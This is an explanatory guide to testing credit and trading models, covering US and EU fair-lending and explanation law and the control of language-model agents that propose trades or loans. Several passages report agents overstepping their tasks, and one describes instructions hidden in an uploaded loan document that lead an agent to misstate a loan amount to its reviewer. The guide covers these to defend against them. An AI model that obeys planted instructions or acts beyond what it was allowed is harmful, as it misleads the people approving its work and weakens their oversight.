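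This last condition gave lenders a reason to look for alternative models. Developers train many versions of a model with different inputs and settings, sometimes adding a penalty for large gaps between groups. They compare the versions on loans they did not use for training. The table gives invented results for a lender that earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, as in the earlier example. Group A makes up three-quarters of the applicants, and every version approves the same total number of people.

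| Model | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Ratio | Default rate of approved borrowers | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 3.00% | $171 |
| One input removed | 59% | 48% | 0.81 | 3.02% | $170 |
| Mild penalty | 58% | 51% | 0.88 | 3.10% | $167 |
| Strong penalty | 57% | 54% | 0.95 | 3.80% | $137 |

Removing one input costs the lender less than $1 per loan, so the lender would struggle to argue that it needs the original model. The strong penalty costs a fifth of the lender's profit, which gives it a much better defence for keeping that model. The mild penalty costs about $4 per loan, and neither ECOA nor the old commentary set a figure for how much a lender should give up.

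The lender also has to show that these differences are real. With 10,000 approved loans in the test data, the standard error of a 3% default rate is about 0.17 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the original model and the one with the mild penalty. Comparing the models on the same loans reduces this uncertainty, but repayment is unknown for applicants who never received a loan. As with backtests, developers who pick the best of many versions need fresh data to measure its real advantage.

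The input to remove is sometimes easy to identify. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student lender Earnest Operations, describes a model that used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who would have repaid reliably could lose points because of other students' defaults. Earnest stopped using the input in that model in 2017 and denies breaking the law.

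### Arguments over outcome tests

People who favour outcome tests argue that intent is very hard to prove when a program derives its rules from past data. A model can produce a racial gap that nobody at the lender wanted or noticed. An approval test can reveal the gap without evidence of motive, and the search for alternatives can then show whether the gap was necessary.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, received the opposing arguments when it consulted on removing the effects test. One industry group said lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy borrowers and drop unnecessary policies. This incentive is weak for the second model in the table, because the lender would lose 86 cents per loan by switching and so has no commercial reason to look for that model.

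The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that removed the test, raises the stronger objection that fear of liability may deter lenders from adopting new methods that would widen access to credit. Suppose an old model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and a new one approves 64% and 48%. The new model approves a larger share of both groups, but the ratio of their approval rates falls from 0.80 to 0.75, so a lender that treated four-fifths as a pass mark would keep the old one.

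Something similar happened with Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks. In 2019 the CFPB published results supplied by Upstart, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23–29% across the racial, ethnic and sex groups tested. Relman Colfax, a law firm that later monitored the model under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups, still found a substantial approval gap for Black applicants. The firm and Upstart could not agree on whether an alternative model with a smaller gap was accurate enough to use.

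These examples are a stronger argument against a fixed pass mark than against the old legal test, because under that test a low ratio only started the inquiry and the lender could still justify its model.

The CFPB also objects that the effects test pushes lenders to take race into account when they design their policies, which it considers constitutionally doubtful. In a typical search for alternatives, the lender uses racial data to choose a formula, but the finished model applies that formula to everyone and never receives an applicant's race. The Supreme Court has not decided whether lenders may use racial data this way.

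### US law in late 2026

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, and in April 2026 it adopted the change. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the test does not apply under ECOA. The CFPB reasons that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics without mentioning effects, whereas the Supreme Court has relied on language about effects when recognising disparate impact under other laws. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Lenders still break the law if they design or apply a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

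The effects test still applies to loans secured on homes, under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's rule does not alter state laws, as Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. Federal enforcement has weakened further because the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

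Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's changes. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that four organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. According to Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026), the CFPB urged the judge in November to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely a policy disagreement. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announces the second suit, which two other groups filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

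If a court strikes down the rule, lenders may still have a defence for what they did while it was in force. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points to a section of the Act that protects anyone who followed an official CFPB rule in good faith. The main uncertainty is what counts as good faith. The defence does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or independent state laws, so a lender that stops testing its models takes a considerable risk. But when lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to test themselves, it declined to add this to the regulation.

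Massachusetts used its consumer protection law and ECOA against Earnest, a student loan lender. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and that, until June 2023, it automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay. Anyone who read the list of automatic refusal rules could have found this one without a statistical test.

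The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update. It also bars Earnest from using college default rates or school rankings as inputs. The office argued, among other things, that using college default rates broke ECOA and therefore state law. The CFPB's new reading weakens that argument, but the office also alleged that the practice was unfair, a claim that does not depend on ECOA.

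### Where the stated reasons come from

Under the 2026 rule, refused applicants still have a right to specific reasons. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

For a scorecard that awards points, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. In this example, the pass mark is 150 and the applicant has 120 points.

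| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 58 | 8 | 80 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 60 | 20 | 62 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 15 |

The applicant's main problem is debt when compared with people who barely passed, but payment history when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to know how to qualify.

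Machine-learning models are harder to explain because their inputs can act together. Suppose a model starts with a default risk of 4%. It adds 8 percentage points if the applicant has a recent missed payment, a credit card near its limit, or both. It adds another 2 points if the applicant has been in their job for less than a year. The lender refuses anyone above 7%, so it refuses an applicant with all three problems, whose risk is 14%.

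One explanation method corrects a single input at a time and measures how far the risk falls. Correcting only the missed payment or only the card changes nothing, because either one is enough to add the full 8 points. A longer time in the job reduces the risk to 12%, so this method identifies the new job as the main reason.

Another common method, based on Shapley values, starts with an applicant who has none of the problems. It adds the problems in every possible order and averages the increase that each one causes. The missed payment adds 8 points when it comes before the card and nothing when it comes after, so its average is 4. The card also gets 4 and the new job gets 2, so this method ranks the new job last.

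### Testing a reason by rescoring

A lender can check which explanation would help the applicant by changing the inputs and running the model again:

| Change to the application | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time in the job | 12% | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 14% | Refuse |
| Card well below its limit | 14% | Refuse |
| No missed payment, and card well below its limit | 6% | Approve |

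A letter that mentioned only the new job would mislead this applicant, who might wait a year, apply again and get another refusal. The letter should give both the missed payment and the card as reasons. A test that changes one input at a time would never find this pair, so the lender has to try combinations as well.

The changed application also has to be possible. If the tester raises someone's income, the software must recalculate the ratio of debt to income, or the model will score a person who could not exist. The tester can also change factors that the letter does not mention. If those changes improve the score more than correcting the stated problems does, the letter probably gives the wrong reasons. A lender can run these tests automatically on every refusal and hold back any letter that fails until someone finds the cause.

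Rescoring an application does not show whether the refusal letter gives the right reason. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest employees who refused an application manually had to choose reasons from a fixed menu. Some versions of the menu left out the educational factors that Earnest's models used. If the true reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a program to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the model's decision.

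The settlement requires Earnest to have a way to validate each reason on every notice. A simple way for a lender to test the whole process is to submit artificial applications, each with one serious defect, and read the resulting notices. If an application fails only because of the applicant's college but the notice lists a short credit history as the reason, the lender has found an error that testing the model alone would not reveal.

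### Explanations and credit scoring in EU law

In the EU, much of the law on automated refusals comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

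In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which a lender can find out by rescoring. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

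The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they only detect fraud, and adds duties for their developers and the lenders that use them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lenders will have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They will also have to keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

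The Act sets no minimum approval ratio and does not specify how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap between groups. Lenders will have to choose their own limits and be ready to defend them.

### What human review of a refusal changes

Where the GDPR allows a fully automated refusal, the applicant can generally contest the decision, present their own view and ask for a person to review it. A reviewer is most useful when the applicant provides information the model lacked, such as proof that a missed payment belonged to someone else.

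Appeals by UK businesses suggest that such reviews can make a large difference. The main UK banks began letting businesses appeal credit refusals in 2011. Russel Griggs, the external reviewer, reported that the banks reversed about 40% of the decisions appealed in the first year. This figure is a poor guide to refusals in general, because businesses with good grounds were more likely to appeal. If 2% of refused applicants appeal and 40% of them succeed, the process changes 0.8% of all refusals.

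Asking someone to review every recommendation does not reliably correct a biased model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

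Reviewers can also introduce unfairness. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that, until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model without a written policy on exceptions or a consistent record of them, and that some applicants with similar finances got different results. A lender should therefore record every override with its reason, and calculate approval ratios before and after human review. If the model approves the two groups at similar rates but the final decisions do not, the reviewers have created the gap.

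A reviewer who reverses only 1% of refusals may be checking a good model carefully or approving a poor model's decisions without looking. To find out which, the lender can plant known errors among the refusals, as a trading desk can among its orders, and count how many the reviewer catches before the letters go out.

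## Checking language models and agents that propose trades or loans

The credit models described so far turn a fixed list of inputs into a score. A language model can instead read an applicant's payslips and recommend a loan, or read a news story and propose a trade. An agent can also fetch the credit file or place the order.

### What is different about a language model

A scorecard returns only a number, so a tester can plot the results and look for odd ones, but a language model may return any text. Its response to a loan application might be an approval, a request for another payslip, or an offer of a product the lender doesn't sell. Developers usually require answers in a form with fixed fields and reject any others, but a correctly formatted field can still contain a wrong number.

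A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In a single-author preprint, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) put 32 invented financial cases to Claude Opus 5, 30 times each. In one of the 960 runs, the model referred a credit application that it otherwise approved, and gave a defensible reason. A much smaller model with its default random settings gave its most common answer in only 83% of runs. A few repeats can easily miss such variation. A model with a 10% chance of deviating on each run will still give ten identical answers in a row about 35% of the time.

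With agents, errors also accumulate over several steps. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 90% of cases without an error. At a lender that handles 200 applications a day, the agent would make at least one error on about 19 of them.

Testing the language model alone also leaves out the tools and permissions that determine what an agent can do. The same agent can place an order with a trading login but not with read-only access. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) therefore propose testing each agent as the firm has deployed it, and retesting it after a change to its model, tools or access. They see a need for a shared standard partly because recent US guidance on model risk excludes these systems.

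### Propose, test and release

In the main design for controlling such a system, the language model can only propose a trade or loan, in a fixed format. Ordinary code then tests the proposal against limits and data, and a person or a fixed rule releases it. The table follows an invented trade and an invented loan through these steps.

| Layer | Trade | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes | Buy 4,000 shares at no more than £5.02, because the company has won a £40 million contract | Lend £8,000 over three years at 6%, because the applicant takes home £2,400 a month |
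| Code tests | The story exists and names this company, and the order is within the limits on price, size and total position | The payslip shows £2,400, the applicant can afford the payment of £243 a month, and the credit score passes the cut-off |
| A person or rule releases | A trader approves it, because the firm's rule releases only orders below £5,000 | An underwriter approves it, because the bank records show a lower income than the payslip |
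| Errors that may still pass | The company had announced the same contract a month earlier | The payslip is a forgery |

The code has to get its facts, such as the current share price, independently of the model, or one error could make both the proposal and the test wrong. For the loan, the code should calculate the monthly payment itself and search the payslip for the stated income. It can also compare that income with payments into the applicant's bank account, which would show whether the model had copied an annual salary into the monthly field.

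*AllPath*, a 2026 workshop poster by Zhang and Meng Li, describes a trading agent that can propose orders and changes to its own trading rules but can't approve either. The agent ran from August to October 2026 on an account with simulated money. Code limits the value of each order and the number of trades a day, and prevents the agent from changing who has to approve its trades.

A proposal can go out of date while it waits for approval. During the first weeks, AllPath's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a change to the rules. A review before the software's release had found that approving an old proposal could undo a later change that tightened a stop-loss, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. The system no longer applies a proposal if the rules have changed since the agent made it. A lender should likewise repeat its tests just before paying out, because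 the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere in the meantime.

### Stopping numbers that the input does not justify

If a loan application leaves out the loan's length, a language model may assume one and return a precise monthly payment. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026), a conference paper, tests a way to prevent this. Its software prepares a file for each of 250 financial formulas, listing the inputs the formula needs, the values it accepts and the points that are often ambiguous. The language model chooses the formula and fills in the inputs. Code then looks for missing or impossible values, the model looks for unresolved ambiguities, and code does the calculation.

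The loan formula takes a rate of 6% as 0.06. If the model enters 6, a rule against rates of 1 or more stops the calculation. The rule would miss the same mistake with a rate of 0.9%, because 0.9 is below the limit. The formula would treat it as 90%, and the monthly payment on £8,000 over three years would be £648 instead of £225. The model therefore has to detect the ambiguity and request clarification.

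Ko and colleagues compared this system with a language model that had the same formulas and was told to watch for the same problems, but had no separate checks. They tested both on 250 sound questions and 80 flawed ones, made, for example, by removing an input or adding an impossible value.

| | Instructions only | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions that got a number | 27.5% | 10.4% |
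| Sound questions that got an answer | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| Sound questions that got a wrong number | 0.9% | 2.8% |

At these rates, separate checks would produce fewer bad numbers than instructions alone if more than about 10% of questions are flawed, and more if the share is lower. If 200 of 1,000 questions are flawed, instructions alone would produce about 62 bad numbers and separate checks about 43. If only 50 are flawed, the figures are 22 and 32. The 10% threshold is rough because the 2.8% represents only seven wrong answers.

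The flawed questions also favour the separate checks, since the researchers derived the questions from the same files that the checks use. In a fairer test, five people with financial training labelled 80 new questions and decided that 46 should not get a number. The system with separate checks gave a number for four of these, and the system that had only instructions gave one for six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate checks also stopped the system from answering 27 of the 34 questions that deserved a number, usually because it found no suitable formula. A lender that needs a few standard calculations can write a file for each of them, but an analyst who asks varied questions would often get no answer.

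### How much output people still have to check

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), another single-author preprint, tested four language models on six document tasks, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling account balances. Each model worked in three ways, for a total of 72 configurations: with a plain request, with a request for citations and a stated confidence, and with a further pass in which it checked its own answers. Ahuja ran each case three times.

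In 57 configurations, the model got one case entirely right in a single run, which is all a demonstration would show. Only 32 of these met a standard for production, which required 99% accuracy, the same answers on repeated runs, citations that appeared in the document, and lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Of the other 25, 22 missed the accuracy requirement, so testing more cases would have exposed most of the failures.

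Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep errors in the final output at or below 1%. Without a stated confidence, the reviewer doesn't know where to look, so Ahuja counted the share as 100%. With citations and confidence, the share fell to 49%. Part of this drop comes from setting the starting point at 100%. In three of 20 configurations, errors exceeded 1% when the reviewer skipped the rest of the output. The self-checking pass reduced the share to 44%, but errors then exceeded 1% in four of 20 configurations, and the work took 2.3 times as long as with a plain request.

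The 49% refers to separate items of information, so a lender can't assume that half its applications need no review. Suppose an application has ten items, each with a 49% chance of needing a check. If these chances are independent, 99.9% of applications would have at least one item to check. The underwriter would save time on each application but still have to open nearly all of them.

None of Ahuja's tasks was a loan or trading decision, and most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones. One answer key was also wrong at first, so Ahuja marked two models down for correct answers. A lender that builds its own test set should investigate whenever several models give the same "wrong" answer.

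### Whether the reasons can be trusted

A language model will usually give a fluent reason for its proposal, but it may have reached the proposal some other way. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) warns of this risk when banks use language models to explain other models' decisions. The preprint reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, but the warning comes from earlier research.

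Rescoring, which tests the reasons in a refusal letter, also works here. In the example trade, the tester could reduce the contract in the story from £40 million to £4 million and run each version 20 times, because the model's answers vary. If the model proposes buying in 18 runs with the real story and 17 with the altered one, the size of the contract probably made little difference. If it proposes buying in only three runs with the altered story, the size mattered. The firm still has to judge whether the contract's size is a good reason to buy.

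Developers may ask other language models to judge an investment argument because later profits are slow, noisy evidence and backtests may be contaminated. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company Blossom AI, examined how reliable such judges are. Four language models made and explained 1,000 trading decisions based on cryptocurrency prices, and three models scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

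The judges' agreement averaged 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.20 on whether an explanation took account of the portfolio's limits, such as available cash. A firm shouldn't need a language model for that question, because code can compare the trade with the limits.

The judges agreed closely but shared a weakness, so their agreement did not show that their scores were right. Chang and colleagues added 50 explanations that were long, confident and wrong, and 50 that were short and correct. The judges gave the wrong ones an average of 1.44 points and the correct ones 1.54, while ordinary explanations averaged 4.35.

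Something other than length probably lowered the scores of the specially written explanations. Chang and colleagues suggest that the judges penalise explanations shorter than about 60 words, but 84% of one model's ordinary explanations were that short, and its average score was within 0.02 points of those of two models that wrote longer ones. The study didn't compare the scores with later profits, so it provides no evidence that firms can use the scores to choose profitable trades.

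### Reproducing a decision months later

If a refused applicant complains after six months, the lender may have to show how it reached the decision. It may be unable to if the provider has replaced the language model, which is one of several problems Han studied. Han ran the 32 invented cases on four successive versions of Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The second version gave the same usual decisions as the first, but by the third version three of the 32 had changed, all to more cautious ones. The newest version no longer let users reduce the randomness of its answers.

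The same problem can affect an ordinary credit model. Han built a simple one from 5,808 past records, then rebuilt it from 7,745. Both versions ranked applicants equally well, with an AUC of 0.79, but they gave different decisions for 23 of 1,937 applicants. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%. The cut-off for refusal was 55%, so the old version refused the application and the new one referred it to a person. A lender that had kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal. A lender can solve this by keeping old versions of a model it owns, but it usually can't keep a copy of a language model that runs on a provider's computers.

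A model can also be useless even if its answers never change. With randomness switched off, a small language model approved all 32 real credit applications in every run, including 12 that Han's simple credit model had refused. A repeatability test should therefore also count how many applications the model approves, refuses and refers.

Splitting the work among several agents can also change decisions. With randomness off, a single agent and a chain of ten, all using the same small model, reached the same decision on only 16 of the 32 invented cases. A lender should treat a new arrangement of agents as a material change, even if the model stays the same. Han's samples and most of the models were very small, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does at real lenders.

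The propose, test and release design makes decisions easier to reproduce if the lender uses the language model only to read documents, such as payslips, and lets fixed code decide. The lender can save the documents, the figures the model extracted and the version of the code. It can then rerun the decision from those figures even after the provider withdraws the model, and a person can check the figures against the documents. If the lender instead asks the model whether an applicant seems reliable, it can record the answer but cannot dependably reproduce it.

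### What human approval catches

There are few published measurements of people approving agents' proposals in finance, and AllPath's come from one operator, the poster's first author. For two and a half weeks, the agent's nightly review could change its trading rules only with his approval. He approved four proposed changes and rejected two. Both rejected changes had passed the code's tests, but he disagreed with the agent's view of the market for semiconductor shares.

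For the next five weeks, these changes took effect automatically if they passed the tests. The agent made 56 changes and the code blocked none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, after a median of eight days. He may have had other reasons for some of the removals, but he seems to have been reviewing the changes after they took effect. A trading rule can place many orders in eight days, and removing the rule does not reverse those orders.

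The operator also discussed changes with the agent in a chat, where he approved 53 of the 54 proposals he decided on. This does not show that he was careless, because he may have asked for many of the changes himself, and most of the proposals may have been good. Similarly, a low rate of reversed loan refusals may only mean that most of the refusals were correct.

Some of AllPath's most serious faults got past both the code and the approval process. Four strategies had the status "draft", so the system did not monitor them. Their stop-losses were inactive for days while the screens looked normal. The operator found the problem himself, and the system now displays a "not monitored" label.

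Evidence from outside finance suggests that people miss many bad proposals. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 (40%) that went beyond its task. They stopped more than half, so their review was useful as an additional check, but a firm could not rely on it alone.

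*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a small preprint, followed 400 people who reviewed software written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

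People do not always defer to a computer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Underwriters and traders may behave differently. Disagreeing with the computer is also useful only if the person tends to be right.

### When approval becomes a formality

None of these studies measured the workload at which reviewers stop checking properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an extreme example from software development, where users who require agents to ask for approval could face hundreds of requests in one session. Of 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

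A lender can calculate the maximum number of applications its reviewers can check properly. Suppose an underwriter needs at least eight minutes to compare an application with the payslips and bank statements, and has six hours a day to do this. The underwriter can then check at most 45 applications a day. If the agent sends 180, the underwriter has an average of two minutes for each and can properly check at most a quarter of them.

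Sending fewer cases for approval can greatly reduce the number of underwriters a lender needs. At eight minutes each, reviewing 400 applications a day would take about 53 hours and require nine underwriters. If fixed rules could safely settle 300 of them, reviewing the remaining 100 would take about 13 hours and require three underwriters. The lender should still check a random sample of the 300, because otherwise it won't discover errors in the rules.

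Reviewers may be able to check fewer cases well than their time allows, because their attention can decline before their time runs out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, time per case, how long cases have been waiting, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. Suppose a lender plants 50 errors while its underwriters handle 30 cases a day and another 50 while they handle 60. If they catch 45 in the first period and 30 in the second, the difference is too large to be chance, and 60 cases a day is too many. With only ten errors in each period, catching nine and then six could easily be chance. The lender also has to make sure that a planted error cannot lead to a real loan if an underwriter misses it.

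Hsu and colleagues would treat a firm's claim that people approve an agent's actions as false if the records showed that reviewers accepted them automatically. Very short review times would be one sign of this. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the underwriter may have left the application open while doing something else.

Reviewers also need the right information. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw the relevant evidence. Adding a summary of the action's consequences seemed to help further, but it was uncertain by how much. For the example trade, the screen could show that the order would bring the firm's holding to 90% of its limit, and link to the current position and the news story. The links would let the trader check the summary, which could be misleading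 if it were wrong. The lender or trading firm also has to count how many good proposals its reviewers reject, since a person who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Other people may try to exploit the approval process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research on anticipating attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A loan applicant could hide instructions in an uploaded document that make the agent describe an £80,000 loan as one for £8,000. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and account number directly from the payment instruction that the lender's system will carry out.

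## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to go live

After testing, someone has to decide whether a system may make real trades or loans. Test results alone can't settle this, because the firm also has to decide what chance of failure it will accept and how much money it could afford to lose.

### Who decides, and what they need to see

At a bank, up to four parties take part in the decision.

| Party | What it decides | What it needs to see |
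|---|---|---|
| Builder | Whether to propose a release | Every test result, including those of abandoned versions |
| Independent validator | Whether the evidence supports the proposed use | The system, its data and code, and the tests it failed |
| Risk committee | Whether the firm can afford the remaining risk | The validator's own report, the largest loss the limits allow, and who can stop the system |
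| Supervisor | In most cases, nothing before release | Records of the other parties' decisions |

Independent validation is a review by people who did not build the system and can object to its use. Validators who receive only the builder's summary can check little more than whether it is consistent. They would not learn, for instance, that a credit model relied on collections calls, which were made only after borrowers missed payments.

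A validator may conclude that fewer than one order in 100,000 is likely to be wrong, but the risk committee has to decide whether that is good enough. Some committee members may run the business that wants the system, so they should not be able to edit the validator's report before the others read it.

Supervisors rarely approve a system in advance. The main exception is that a bank in the EU or the UK needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own model of borrower default to calculate its required capital, the funds it must have to absorb losses. It doesn't need this permission to use a model only for approving loans.

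### What gives a validator the power to refuse

US regulators call a validator's work "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve said in 2011 guidance that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator whose bonus depends on the release date has little incentive to object. One who cannot rerun the model lacks the means to find a fault, and one whose objections nobody has to answer will not stop a release.

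The strongest arrangement is for the deployment software to block new code until the validator has approved it. Senior managers may still need a way to overrule the validator, but they should have to give their reasons in writing and inform the board.

A validator can also approve a system for limited use, which is often more realistic than refusing it outright. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises US national banks, listed limits on a model's use among the tools for managing its risk. For example, the validator might approve a credit model for 400 loans and require another review before the lender makes more.

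Small firms may have nobody suitable to do the review and hire an outside reviewer. Because the firm chooses and pays the reviewer, it may be tempted to ask only about the parts that work. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that the guidance called for a written scope of work. A committee should read that scope before the reviewer's conclusions.

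### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a program gets a proportion p of its orders wrong. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 3,000-test runs would finish without a failure.

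The table applies the rule to a trading desk that sends 200,000 orders a day and a lender that receives 200 applications a day.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at the trading desk | Time at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Minutes | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 days | About 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 150 days | About 410 years |

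A standard of one wrong order in 10 million is less strict than it may sound. The desk sends 50 million orders a year, so at that rate it would still make five errors a year.

If one test fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the desk would need about 47 million tests instead of 30 million. Once the builder fixes the fault, the earlier clean results no longer count toward that total because they came from a different program, though the builder will usually want to include them. Rerunning the old tests shows whether the repair broke anything they covered. The result for the input that exposed the fault is no longer independent evidence, because the builder wrote the repair to pass it.

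The tests also have to detect wrong orders. If the checking software detects only 80% of them, the desk needs 3 ÷ 0.8 ÷ p tests, or 37.5 million. The rule suits errors that should hardly ever happen, such as paying out the wrong amount. It does not apply directly to loan defaults, because even a good credit model approves some people who default.

### Why tests seldom resemble live use

The rule assumes that the test cases are independent and arise as often as they would in live use. Thirty million test orders drawn from 500 days of market data are not 30 million independent tests. If a program fails whenever the exchange closes early, all the orders from an ordinary day provide no more evidence about that fault than a single order would. Five hundred days without a failure show only that failures occur on fewer than about 0.6% of days, which still allows one or two days with failures a year.

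Kinds of input missing from the tests are an even bigger problem. Suppose 0.1% of live orders arrive while trading in a share is paused, the test data contain none of them, and the program gets every one wrong. It could pass 30 million tests and then make 200 errors a day. Software often fails on every input of a particular kind, as Knight's eighth server did with flagged orders.

A system that keeps changing may never accumulate enough evidence. If the trading desk retrains its model every week, each version sends about a million orders before the next one replaces it. That many orders can support a bound of three in a million, which is 30 times the desk's target. The desk can combine results across versions only if it can show that retraining doesn't change the relevant behaviour, for instance because fixed code outside the model controls the order quantity.

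Some loan applicants will look for inputs that the system gets wrong. A fraudster who finds a forged payslip that the system accepts will use it again, and may sell it to others. An error that occurs once in 100,000 honest applications can then occur many times in a week.

Running many tests is still useful because it finds common faults with little effort. A validator can learn more from the tests by asking how many covered each condition, such as early closes, paused shares and missing prices. If none covered a condition, the firm can either create test cases for it or stop the program from trading when it occurs.

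### Setting the first limit from the largest tolerable loss

Testing before release cannot fully reproduce live use, so a firm has to gather part of its evidence after release. Releasing the system in stages limits how much the firm can lose while it gathers that evidence.

Suppose a firm's risk committee decides that one failure of its news-trading program may cost at most £300,000 at full size, and a tenth of that at first. The program only buys shares and must sell them the same day. After looking at past crashes in these shares, the committee assumes that they could fall by 8% before the firm sold them, and that selling quickly would cost another 2%. The position limit is the tolerable loss divided by this 10%:

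£30,000 ÷ 0.10 = £300,000 at first, and £300,000 ÷ 0.10 = £3 million at full size

The limit has to be a hard block that counts unfilled orders. The committee also sets in advance how many clean live orders it needs before each increase in the limit.

| Stage | Clean live orders so far | Failure rate is probably below | Position limit | Largest loss at a 10% cost | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
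| 1 | 0 | Unknown | £300,000 | £30,000 | 3,000 |
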